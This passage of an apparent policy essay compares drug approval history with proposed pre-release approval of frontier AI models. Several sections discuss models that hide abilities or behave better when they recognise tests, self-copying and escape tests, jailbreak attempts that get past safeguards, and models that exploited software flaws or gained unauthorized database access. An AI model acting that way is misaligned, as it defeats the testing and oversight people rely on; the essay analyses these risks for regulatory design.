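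Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the law from these other causes. British companies worked with the same science and had felt the shock of thalidomide at least as strongly, but they did not have to prove formally that a drug worked until 1971. The researchers measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this figure fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so much of the American decline would probably have happened without the 1962 law.

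The law still appears to have had a large effect. Even after treating the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase over the period. When Britain tightened its own law in 1971, its research productivity fell by 58% from the late 1960s to the early 1970s, compared with 26% in the United States. The study has only two years of British data from before 1962, but it is better evidence than Peltzman's model because it compares the United States with another country.

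Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is harder to defend. It assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, objected that doctors often prescribed one drug that experts thought should hardly be used. Peltzman also consulted expert ratings, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new active ingredients were ineffective, but the FDA's review of its pre-1962 approvals found about a third ineffective. The two figures may cover different sets of drugs, but if the FDA's is closer to the truth, the law saved patients more than Peltzman estimated. An economist working for a federal review panel later concluded that the available evidence was not enough to determine the amendments' overall effect on consumers.

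Peltzman estimated the cost of adding proof of effectiveness, tighter control of human trials and an open-ended review to an existing safety check. Under the 1938 law, the FDA could already block a drug it considered unsafe, as long as it acted within 60 days. The study is therefore less relevant to AI than its fame suggests, because it did not compare approval with no approval. An AI rule that covered only safety and let a model go ahead if the regulator missed its deadline would be more like the 1938 system, which Peltzman wanted to restore.

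Klein and Tabarrok's evidence from off-label prescribing has the same limit, because it covers only drugs that have already passed a safety review for at least one use. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has never reviewed, and Klein and Tabarrok argue that this largely unregulated market works well.

### The drug lag and its reversal

Critics also compared the United States with countries where drugs reached patients sooner, and called the difference the drug lag. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that from 1962 to 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. A later study by Wardell's team, covering nine areas of medicine up to March 1979, found a ratio of three or four to one. Drugs that reached both countries were about twice as likely to have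 reached Britain first. The United States was the 32nd country to approve adriamycin, an important cancer drug, and the 51st to approve rifampin, a tuberculosis drug.

A longer list of drugs is better only if the extra drugs are worth having. Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs missing from the United States and generally concluded that American doctors should have had them. The FDA at first denied there was a problem. In 1973 the head of its drug bureau told the Senate that Americans were not deprived of any significant drug whose safety and effectiveness had been adequately shown. Seidman noted that this was nearly true by definition, since the FDA decided what counted as adequate. A year later Richard Crout, the bureau's new director, withdrew the claim and said that the law's standards made any lag in important drugs inevitable.

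The law was not the only cause, though. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block new heart medicines, and that the agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. Approvals resumed after the agency changed the management.

Wardell calculated that practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. Defenders of the FDA had cited the drug as an example of the toxicity that Americans had avoided. Wardell knew about the side effects but considered them small beside the benefit. Doctors would not have used the drug optimally in practice, however, so the delay presumably led to fewer deaths than his estimate implies.

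The lag continued through the 1980s. *The drug lag*, a study of drug introductions from 1977 through 1987, found that the United States was 1.9 years behind Britain both from 1978 to 1982 and in the following five years. Econlib cites a Tufts University study of 46 new drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986, which found that 72% had already been available abroad, for an average of 5.5 years. The Tufts figure is probably larger because it compares the United States with foreign markets in general, not just Britain.

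Since then the position has largely reversed. The FDA reports that 32 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025, or 70%, were approved in the United States before any other country. The FDA can still veto drugs, and companies must still prove that their drugs work, so neither rule makes a long lag unavoidable. Faster reviews after 1992 probably explain part of the change, and even Klein and Tabarrok praise the user-fee reforms. Companies also have good commercial reasons to apply first in a large market where drug prices are high, so we can't attribute the whole change to the FDA.

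These comparisons leave out drugs that companies never developed because the cost of trials discouraged them. Those drugs were an important part of the loss Peltzman described, and the reversal of the lag is not evidence that this loss has shrunk. To reduce it, Wardell wanted the FDA to approve most drugs after phase 2 and replace phase 3 with close monitoring of patients once the drugs were on sale. That would have made approval much cheaper while leaving the FDA's veto in place.

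### Why opponents expect AI to fare worse

Chilson contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "often come and go in just 10-15 months". Most of those years go into discovery and trials, so the comparison exaggerates the delay a review would add. Still, the FDA's review alone now takes about 8 or 12 months, which would use up most of such a model's life. The drug record therefore supports the objection if an AI agency worked at the FDA's pace. But if every developer faced the same delay, each model's successor would also arrive late, so users would stay a fixed time behind the best available technology rather than lose most of each model's useful life.

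Chilson also argues that delaying a model would do more damage than delaying a drug, because a model has so many uses. Delaying a cancer drug harms people with that cancer, while delaying a model might hold back medical diagnosis, fraud detection and the repair of security flaws all at once. The drug evidence can't test this claim, since no drug has so many uses. The claim is plausible, but people waiting for a new model usually have the previous one and lose only the improvement, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease may have nothing. Chilson acknowledges that models have dangerous uses, and these would multiply along with the good ones.

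Opponents also worry about foreign competition. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) warned that a patchwork of state laws would cede leadership to China, and that federal approval would hold AI back as it had held back medicines. Drug research did move abroad as American rules tightened. Wardell found that companies ran the first human tests abroad for about 10% of American-discovered drugs up to 1969, and for perhaps as many as 45% by the late 1970s. But any drug sold in the United States needs the FDA's approval, so companies could not avoid the rule there by moving abroad. Foreign competition could well be a bigger problem for AI. A rule could require foreign companies to get approval before selling Americans access to their models, but it would have trouble stopping Americans from downloading an open-weight model published overseas.

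Approval might also burden some U.S. developers more than others. Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that established developers could absorb the cost of approval more easily than startups. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation tightened.

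The political objection is that a government that can block a developer's revenue can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) suggested that an administration might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services a year later. Regulators then started withholding approval until satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values", which turned the registry into a licensing system.

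The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, criticized that year's federal reviews of AI models and expects an American AI regulator to punish companies that the government dislikes. It considers this risk especially high for a product that can create expressive content. Chilson adds that requiring approval for such a product might be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it.

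The drug record supports the worry about political influence, though it has little to do with speech. In the early 1970s, FDA leaders appointed under President Nixon sidelined reviewers whom they considered too hostile to the drug industry. A federal investigation later found that these leaders had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods, but it did not find that the industry controlled the agency. The episode shows that new leadership can change how a regulator uses its veto without any change in the law. Courts may do little to prevent this. Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had argued drug cases for and against the government, wrote in 1970 that hardly one judge in a hundred would rule against the FDA once it warned of danger. American judges would probably scrutinize a restriction on speech more closely, and they are far more independent than Chinese judges, so China's experience is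 better evidence of how a veto can expand than of how far it would expand in the United States.

Most of these opponents accept some government testing. Loesel would have developers share their most capable new models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, a few weeks before release. The center would look for threats but could not block a release, so an administration would have no approval to trade for favors. Lyons relies more on lawsuits and companies' concern for their reputations, and points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 after finding that the model could exploit software flaws, though no law required this. Anthropic's decision did not bind its competitors, and under Loesel's plan a developer that disagreed with the government's findings could release its model anyway.

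## The case for proof of safety before release

If every developer decides for itself what is safe to release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the public may get whatever the least cautious one is willing to release. Supporters of approval would make developers convince someone else first that a model is safe. Gary Marcus told the Senate hearing in 2023 that if a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* estimates that ChatGPT had about that many users within two months of its launch.

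### Hinton's proposal

The best-known recent call came from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported that Hinton wanted an FDA-style approval system for AI, an idea he had raised on a podcast on October 6, 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that a company can't simply put a new drug on the market but has to convince the FDA, which takes a lot of work and costs something like a billion dollars. He added that AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

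A longer Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), mixes Hinton's remarks with its own commentary. According to the summary, the idea came up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton attended. He doesn't want to stop AI, which he considers too useful and profitable to halt, and he compares regulation more to a steering wheel than to a brake.

Neither account describes a test that a model would have to pass, but Hinton's remarks suggest what he would want one to detect. According to 虎嗅网, he worries that a model might hide its abilities, or behave better during testing than in use. He also pointed out that a stored model does nothing by itself, and that the danger begins when a company runs it, which testing requires. Approval at the point of release would come too late to address the risk from testing.

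Hinton guesses that the situation could become much worse within a year or two. If he is right, there is little time to build an agency. Congress took more than five years to pass the 1938 drug law. Hinton has since also backed an open letter calling for an international AI regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. In November, he predicted an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, such as a huge failure of the power grid or the banks, according to Loupia (2026), in *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*.

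### Evidence that firms would not otherwise gather

A company that runs a large, honest test of its own product risks losing sales if the result is bad. If the result is good, rivals with similar products may benefit without paying for the test, and buyers may distrust the result because the seller produced it. A regulator's veto over release changes this calculation, because a company that skips the test can't sell the product.

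AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes this argument from the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project. Kapczynski has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA's later finding that some drugs it approved before 1962 were ineffective supports this, since doctors had been prescribing them for years. AI Now Institute considers AI similarly opaque and would value an approval system partly for the records the system produced, which outside experts could study and courts could use later.

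The drug record also suggests that early, small tests are often misleading. In 2017 the FDA published *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results*, a review of drugs, vaccines and medical devices that had looked promising in phase 2. Phase 3 did not confirm that the product worked in 14 cases, did not confirm that it was safe in one, and confirmed neither in the other seven.

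One of the 22 was torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug meant to prevent heart disease. It blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL, the "good" kind, and into LDL, the "bad" kind. In phase 2 it improved both levels but raised blood pressure slightly. Pfizer then enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease in a phase 3 trial. Half took torcetrapib with a statin, an established cholesterol drug, and half took the statin alone. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and cut LDL by 25%, but more of the people taking it were dying. In December 2006 the trial's independent monitors advised Pfizer to stop, and it did. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reports 93 deaths among people taking torcetrapib and 59 among those taking the statin alone.

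The difference is 34 deaths among about 7,500 people over roughly 18 months. At that rate, a million similar patients taking torcetrapib would have suffered about 4,500 extra deaths in the same period. Doctors would have had trouble noticing the increase, because people at high risk of heart disease often die of it anyway.

Torcetrapib is strong evidence for large trials but weaker evidence for the FDA's veto. Pfizer stopped the trial on its monitors' advice, so the FDA never had to rule on the drug. The FDA had approved earlier drugs because they lowered LDL cholesterol, and torcetrapib's LDL results were good until the trial ended. A regulator that asked only for cholesterol readings could have approved it. The FDA chose the 22 cases and had an interest in defending large trials, so the cases can't show how often such reversals happen.

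Like those cholesterol readings, scores on standard AI tests are quick to obtain and stand in for what people want to know, which is how the model will behave in use. Torcetrapib's harm came to light when thousands of people took the drug under supervision. For AI, this argues for a limited release to monitored users before a general one, perhaps more than for longer laboratory testing.

### A judge the firm will meet again

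Carpenter and Ezell's point about reputation was that a company with more products on the way has reason to stay on good terms with its regulator. A simple model shows when this would work. Suppose a company gains G by hiding a bad test result. With probability q the agency finds out, and because it then trusts the company less, it spends d extra months on each of the company's next n products. Each month of delay costs the company c. Hiding the result is a losing bet if:

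q × n × d × c > G

Suppose a company would gain $300 million by hiding the result and has a one in two chance of being caught. If it is caught, the agency adds two months to each of its later reviews, at a cost to the company of $100 million a month. A company with one more product to come expects to lose $100 million by hiding the result, so it gains by cheating. A company with five more expects to lose $500 million, so it does better by being honest. If the chance of discovery falls to one in five, the second company's expected loss drops to $200 million, and it gains by cheating too.

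The incentive would be much weaker for a startup with a single model than for a large developer that plans to release many more. It could also fail for a developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead, because it might not care what the regulator thought of it afterwards. This exception is a problem because a regulator would most want to know about a model that powerful.

Repeated meetings with companies can also make a regulator more lenient. The AI Now Institute calls the movement of staff between the FDA and the drug industry an endemic problem. An AI agency would deal with a handful of very large developers, so this risk may well be greater for AI than for drugs.

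### Buyers who trust what is on sale

Supporters also argue that screening can enlarge a market. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010) developed this idea in *Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence*. If buyers can't judge quality for themselves, bad products make them wary of good ones too. A regulator that removes many bad products gives buyers reason to try the rest.

Imagine 100 products that look alike. Seventy are good and worth $100 each to the buyer, while the other 30 each do $300 of damage. A buyer who picks at random can expect to lose $20, so a sensible buyer stays away. Now suppose a regulator refuses 24 of the bad products and, by mistake, seven of the good ones. Of the 69 still on sale, 63 are good and six are bad, and the buyer's expected result is:

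(63 × $100 − 6 × $300) ÷ 69 = $65

This partly answers the critics' argument about invisible losses. The seven good products that the regulator refused are a real loss, and nobody may ever notice it. But without any screening, cautious buyers would have gone without all 70 good ones.

The argument depends on buyers being wary, but the rapid growth of ChatGPT suggests that many AI users have not been. Screening might make more difference to hospitals or banks, which have more to lose from a bad choice. The model also assumes that the buyer suffers the damage. The AI Now Institute distinguishes between the organizations that buy an AI system and the people they use it on, who often have less power. If a company buys a program that sorts job applications badly, the rejected applicants bear much of the harm. More confidence among buyers would not help them and might lead to wider use of such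 programs.

### Which layer to approve

Supporters disagree about what a regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review, focuses on foundation models. These include frontier models, and other companies build products on them. The report bases its proposals on how the FDA regulates the riskiest class of medical devices, though many of the features it recommends copying, such as putting the burden of proof on the developer, also apply to drugs.

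The institute recommends different rules for each stage of the supply chain:

| Stage | Main recommendations | Can a regulator refuse in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the regulator of large training runs; document the model and its data | No |
| Finished model | Approval before sale, with outside audits and possibly trials in real-world conditions | Yes |
| Applications | Existing agencies approve particular uses according to risk | Yes |
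| After release | Report incidents and near misses; restrict, suspend or retire harmful models | No, but it could force a withdrawal |

The Ada Lovelace Institute would place the main approval gate at the finished model because it considers this the most obvious point at which risks can spread. One faulty model may underlie thousands of products. For critical uses, it would add a second gate for the application built on the model. Only two of its sixteen recommendations would create a power to refuse permission in advance. Most of the others concern information, monitoring, funding or liability, and a government could adopt many of them without an approval system.

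The AI Now Institute doubts that approval suits base models. It thinks the FDA's approach transfers most directly to applications, where a regulator can test whether a product is safe and effective for a stated purpose. It sees "potentially intractable challenges" in doing the same for a base model, because the regulator would have to identify every possible harm in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for base models. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their base models so that others can evaluate the applications built on them. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

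This doubt is serious for anyone who wants to approve frontier models, because it comes from a group that generally favors strict regulation. But approving only applications would leave a gap. A criminal can use a general assistant to write an attack on a company's network without needing a specialized application, so an application regulator might have nothing to review. A model regulator could test for a few extreme harms instead of trying to list every one. Sam Altman proposed a similar approach to the Senate in 2023, suggesting tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape. Passing such tests would fall far short of showing that a model is safe, and may be less than Hinton has in mind.

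The AI Now Institute also wants regulators to examine benefits alongside risks. It argues that they can't decide whether a harm is acceptable without knowing what the product is good for, and that AI companies have produced little clear evidence of benefits. The logic is sound, but such proof would probably be expensive, judging by the drug record. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 law roughly doubled the average cost of a new drug. A rule limited to extreme hazards would avoid much of that expense, but it would leave the regulator with little evidence of benefit to weigh against a moderate risk.

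### How supporters answer the charge of delay

The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and help large companies. It suggests lighter rules and practical support for small companies with fewer users. It also wants testing to increase with a product's risk and novelty, and regulators to work with developers from early on so that less remains to be settled at the end. The breakthrough therapy program does something similar for drugs. The lighter rules for small companies are harder to defend, because a company with few users could still release a dangerous model, and anyone could copy it if the company published the parameters.

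The AI Now Institute is less apologetic about delay. It describes a widespread sense in 2023 that a "frenzied" industry needed some friction. It also argues that rules known in advance are more predictable for companies than enforcement that moves from one scandal to the next. That may be true, but predictable rules would still delay releases, and neither institute's summary estimates how long a review would take or what the public would lose in the meantime.

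A regulator that wrongly delays a model for two months can approve it in the third, but it can't undo the release of an open-weight model. This supports a strict standard for models that could cause severe and irreversible harm, though the regulator would still have to work out which models those are. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself says that the exact risks of these models are not fully clear, so supporters are asking developers to prove that their models don't pose dangers that nobody can yet measure well.

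### Whether testing and disclosure would be enough

A government could require the tests and publish the results without having the power to block a release. That would supply much of the evidence that Kapczynski promises. AI Now Institute says that documentation rules alone would be a "step-change" for AI, because companies would have to keep records that regulators could later use against them.

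The main reason to doubt this approach is that drug companies often leave promised studies undone after approval. Heavy fines might improve compliance, but the AI Now Institute observes that large technology firms treat existing fines as a budget item. A fine large enough to outweigh the profits from a major release would work almost like a veto, except that the government would impose it after the release.

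The incentive to protect a reputation depends more directly on the regulator's power to delay a product. In the example above, d is zero if the regulator can't delay anything, so a company that deceived the agency at one review loses nothing at the next, though it might still lose customers or face lawsuits.

Buyers' trust is the benefit that least requires a government veto, since a respected private body could also screen products. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed such a body. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, it would be modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. AI developers would fund it to vet frontier models before release, and it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. But FINRA has power over brokers because the law generally requires them to join it before they deal with the public.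 Without a similar law, a developer that disliked the body's decision on its model could leave. Chilson, in Out of Control, prefers voluntary testing, shared standards, and early access to new models for people who defend computer networks. But Noema argues that voluntary agreements can't replace legal requirements.

A veto matters most when tests reveal a danger, the developer wants to release the model anyway, and other people would suffer the harm. Publishing the results might not stop such a release, because customers who are not at risk may not care. Nobody knows how often this would happen with AI. Drug companies and the FDA disagree fairly often. About three in ten of the agency's drug center's decisions on novel drugs in 2025 were refusals, and in each case a company had thought its evidence was good enough to submit. Some of those refusals were for faults the company could fix, so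 the share that kept a dangerous or useless drug off the market must be smaller.

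## The case that AI models cannot be reviewed like drugs

A veto helps only if the regulator can tell which models are dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that an AI agency could yet do this as the FDA does for drugs. They argue that the FDA's system depends on six conditions, which are an identifiable product, identifiable firms, measurable risks, observable testing, observable development and enforceable bans. The FDA did not create these conditions alone, and patents, insurers, hospitals and a manageable number of drug companies help to maintain them. In 2024 they thought frontier AI met most of the conditions poorly, though they expected that some of this might change and did not call approval impossible.

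### What counts as the product

A drug is a molecule, and a chemist can tell one molecule from another, so the FDA can pool its evidence. If thousands of patients take the same molecule, every case of liver damage among them counts toward a single estimate of the risk.

An AI regulator would first have to decide which models to cover. The usual measure is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes developers disclose how they manage serious risks, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's clear scope but warns that a fixed threshold becomes outdated because algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers could match a model's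 abilities with a tenth of the computation in almost four and a half years.

The threshold became a problem sooner than that. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the old threshold may work better for their models than for Claude.

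Other measures are also incomplete. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A regulator that identified models by their pretraining would have treated them as one product.

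The US government has had the same trouble. In July 2026 it was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but what counted as a frontier model was still unclear (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

### Reviewing every change

Drug companies also change their products after approval, and the FDA has a system for this. A company that wants to change how it makes a drug, or to sell it for a new use, files a supplement to its approved application. The FDA aims to act on 90% of supplements within these times, counted from receipt:

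| Change | Goal |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing change that needs prior approval | 4 months |
| Manufacturing change that does not need prior approval | 6 months |
| New use or other efficacy claim, priority review | 6 months |
| New use or other efficacy claim, standard review | 10 months |

In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 3,454 manufacturing supplements and 280 efficacy supplements, or about 24 for every new marketing application. It met its goals for at least 97% of the manufacturing supplements it had received the year before.

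Frontier models change too quickly for these review periods. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of the year and September 22, or one every 19 days. Three of them were successive versions of Claude Opus. The next table shows when each Opus version could have gone on sale if Anthropic had submitted it on its actual release date and the regulator had taken the full time allowed.

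| Model | Actual release | 4-month review | 6-month review | 10-month review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | November 28, 2026 | March 28, 2027 |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | November 24, 2026 | January 24, 2027 | May 24, 2027 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | March 22, 2027 | July 22, 2027 |

Even with a four-month review, Opus 4.8 would have reached customers six days after Anthropic had Opus 5.5 ready. With a ten-month review, none of the three would be on sale yet. Together, these two companies would submit a flagship model every 19 days, so the regulator would be reviewing about six of them at any time if each review took four months, and about 16 if it took ten. Smaller updates would add to the total.

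Customers also switch models quickly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that a model's half-life in use is six weeks, based on data from Vercel, a web-hosting company. A four-month review would last nearly three half-lives. But customers presumably leave a model mainly because a better one has arrived. A review would delay the better model too, so each model would probably stay in use longer.

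The FDA lets drug companies make some manufacturing changes without prior approval, but a rule that let AI developers release minor updates at once, with checks afterwards, would be riskier. Just over half of the manufacturing supplements in fiscal 2025 were for such changes. This is fairly safe for drugs, because a company can test whether a tablet made by a new process is still the same tablet. A new version of a model is supposed to behave differently, and the size of the update is a poor guide to how differently it will behave. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, as incremental improvements that nonetheless crossed "an invisible line", as programming agents that had often made mistakes became reliable enough for everyday work.

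Nobody could have sorted those two models into the right category without testing them. A regulator might therefore require the same set of tests for every update and start a full review only when the results exceeded some limit. That would spare most updates a long wait, provided the tests caught the dangerous ones.

### What tests can show about rare harms

Drug regulators usually know what harms to look for. Many drugs can damage the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades learning how to detect that damage, measure its severity and estimate how often it leads to more serious harm. A phase 3 trial then shows how many of its patients had liver damage.

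Such a trial is informative even if nobody is harmed. Suppose a drug injures each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of n patients is injured is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a trial of 3,000 patients produces no cases of an injury, the true rate is probably no higher than about 1 in 1,000. With 300 patients, the limit is about 1 in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would take 3 million patients, which no drug company could enroll.

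The rule works only if the tests are independent samples of the conditions in which people will use the product. A developer can run a model three million times, but this favors AI only if the runs meet that condition. Three thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

Conditions in use may also differ from those in the laboratory. Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times without internet access and see no harm. After release, 10% of sessions involve internet access, and 5% of those cause harm. The overall rate of harm is then 1 in 200, five times the upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 that the tests seemed to set. Another million offline tests could still show no harm.

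Deliberate misuse makes a model's failure rate even less informative. Drug side effects occur without anyone trying to cause them, but a criminal can try thousands of requests until one gets past a model's safeguards, then reuse and share it. A failure that ordinary users would see once in a million sessions could therefore become routine for attackers.

Carpenter and Ezell raise a further problem, which also worries Hinton: training may encourage a model to behave well in tests but not in use. The rule of three shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests reveal anything about its usual behavior, so the limit becomes:

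p ≈ 3 ÷ ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognizes 90% of its tests, 3,000 clean results set an upper limit of 1 in 100 on its failure rate, instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes all of them, no number of clean results sets any limit. The regulator would not know what share of the tests the model recognizes, so it could not correct for the effect with confidence. Drug trials do not have this problem because a drug cannot recognize a trial.

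Finally, testers can count only the harms they notice. Drug researchers partly address this by recording all deaths and serious illnesses during a trial, whatever the cause, which is how they found torcetrapib's extra deaths. AI tests have no equivalent count. An answer that would help someone build a weapon can look like any other correct answer, and the harm would happen elsewhere, after the test.

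Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to financial regulators' stress tests, which assess how an institution would cope with a crisis. Such tests existed before the 2008 crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between risks that experts can list but not assign probabilities to and risks that nobody has yet thought of. They consider AI full of the second kind.

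The list of known harms is growing, though. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that some hypothetical risks became documented ones in the year after SB 53 passed. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Regulators can now test for these risks, but measuring a model's general abilities remains hard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Measured capability gains did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

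Drug trials can also miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no such injury. The FDA may well approve the drug and rely on later reports to reveal the problem. That is tolerable when injuries happen to one patient at a time and the agency can act on the early ones, but much less so if the first failure could harm thousands of people at once. The statistical objection is therefore strongest for catastrophes. For more common faults, such as bad medical advice, testers could sample realistic questions and estimate the error rate much as a drug trial does.

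Instead of relying only on a model's answers to test questions, researchers can also examine its internal workings or watch it in realistic settings. Carpenter and Ezell thought such methods promising in 2024, but researchers had often examined internal workings only in small models.

### What a regulator can see

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition that firms be identifiable. A drug company has to identify itself to get a patent and run trials. AI companies face no such requirement, but the cost of training keeps the leading companies few and well known, so a regulator could easily find them. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026).

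The firms that adapt and deploy those models are harder to regulate because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, they often lack the original developer's expertise and information. More efficient training could also bring in many smaller developers, who would struggle to meet heavy reporting requirements.

Testing is much less visible in AI than in medicine. The FDA must know about a human trial before it starts, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about it too. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) contrasts this with AI testing, which mostly happens inside the companies. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework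 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Outside evaluators sometimes see evidence they can't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A government regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to hand over their evidence in confidence. Meeting this condition therefore depends partly on the law, as it did for drugs, so its absence now is a weaker argument against approval than the limits of the tests.

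Companies can also develop models without anyone outside knowing. A secret drug, by contrast, is difficult to sell, because insurers normally pay only for listed drugs from recognized providers. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. The public learned of all three because Anthropic chose to publish the chart. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes regular reporting on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

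Carpenter and Ezell hoped that the companies supplying computing power could detect large training runs. Anthropic's disclosure makes this look harder, since smaller runs are presumably easier to hide. In *backslashN's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) asked whether unmonitored computers might already be powerful enough to produce dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic had said only that "most" of its models fell below 10²⁶ operations, so the largest may have exceeded it. If so, suppliers might detect the largest runs but miss smaller ones that produce nearly as capable a model.

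Some people also get around bans on unapproved drugs, by buying dietary supplements or growing their own cannabis, but most patients still get their medicines from regulated sellers. Many more people could get around an AI ban. An American agency could not recall the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese developers, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that these two models could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable.

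Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries would need to coordinate their AI rules more closely than their drug rules, because the harm from an AI model could spread across borders. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging. European countries long had looser rules than the United States, but they tightened them rather than pulling American standards down, and many observers now consider Europe's rules the stricter of the two. But this tightening took decades, and each country could protect its own patients in the meantime.

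### Learning from lighter rules

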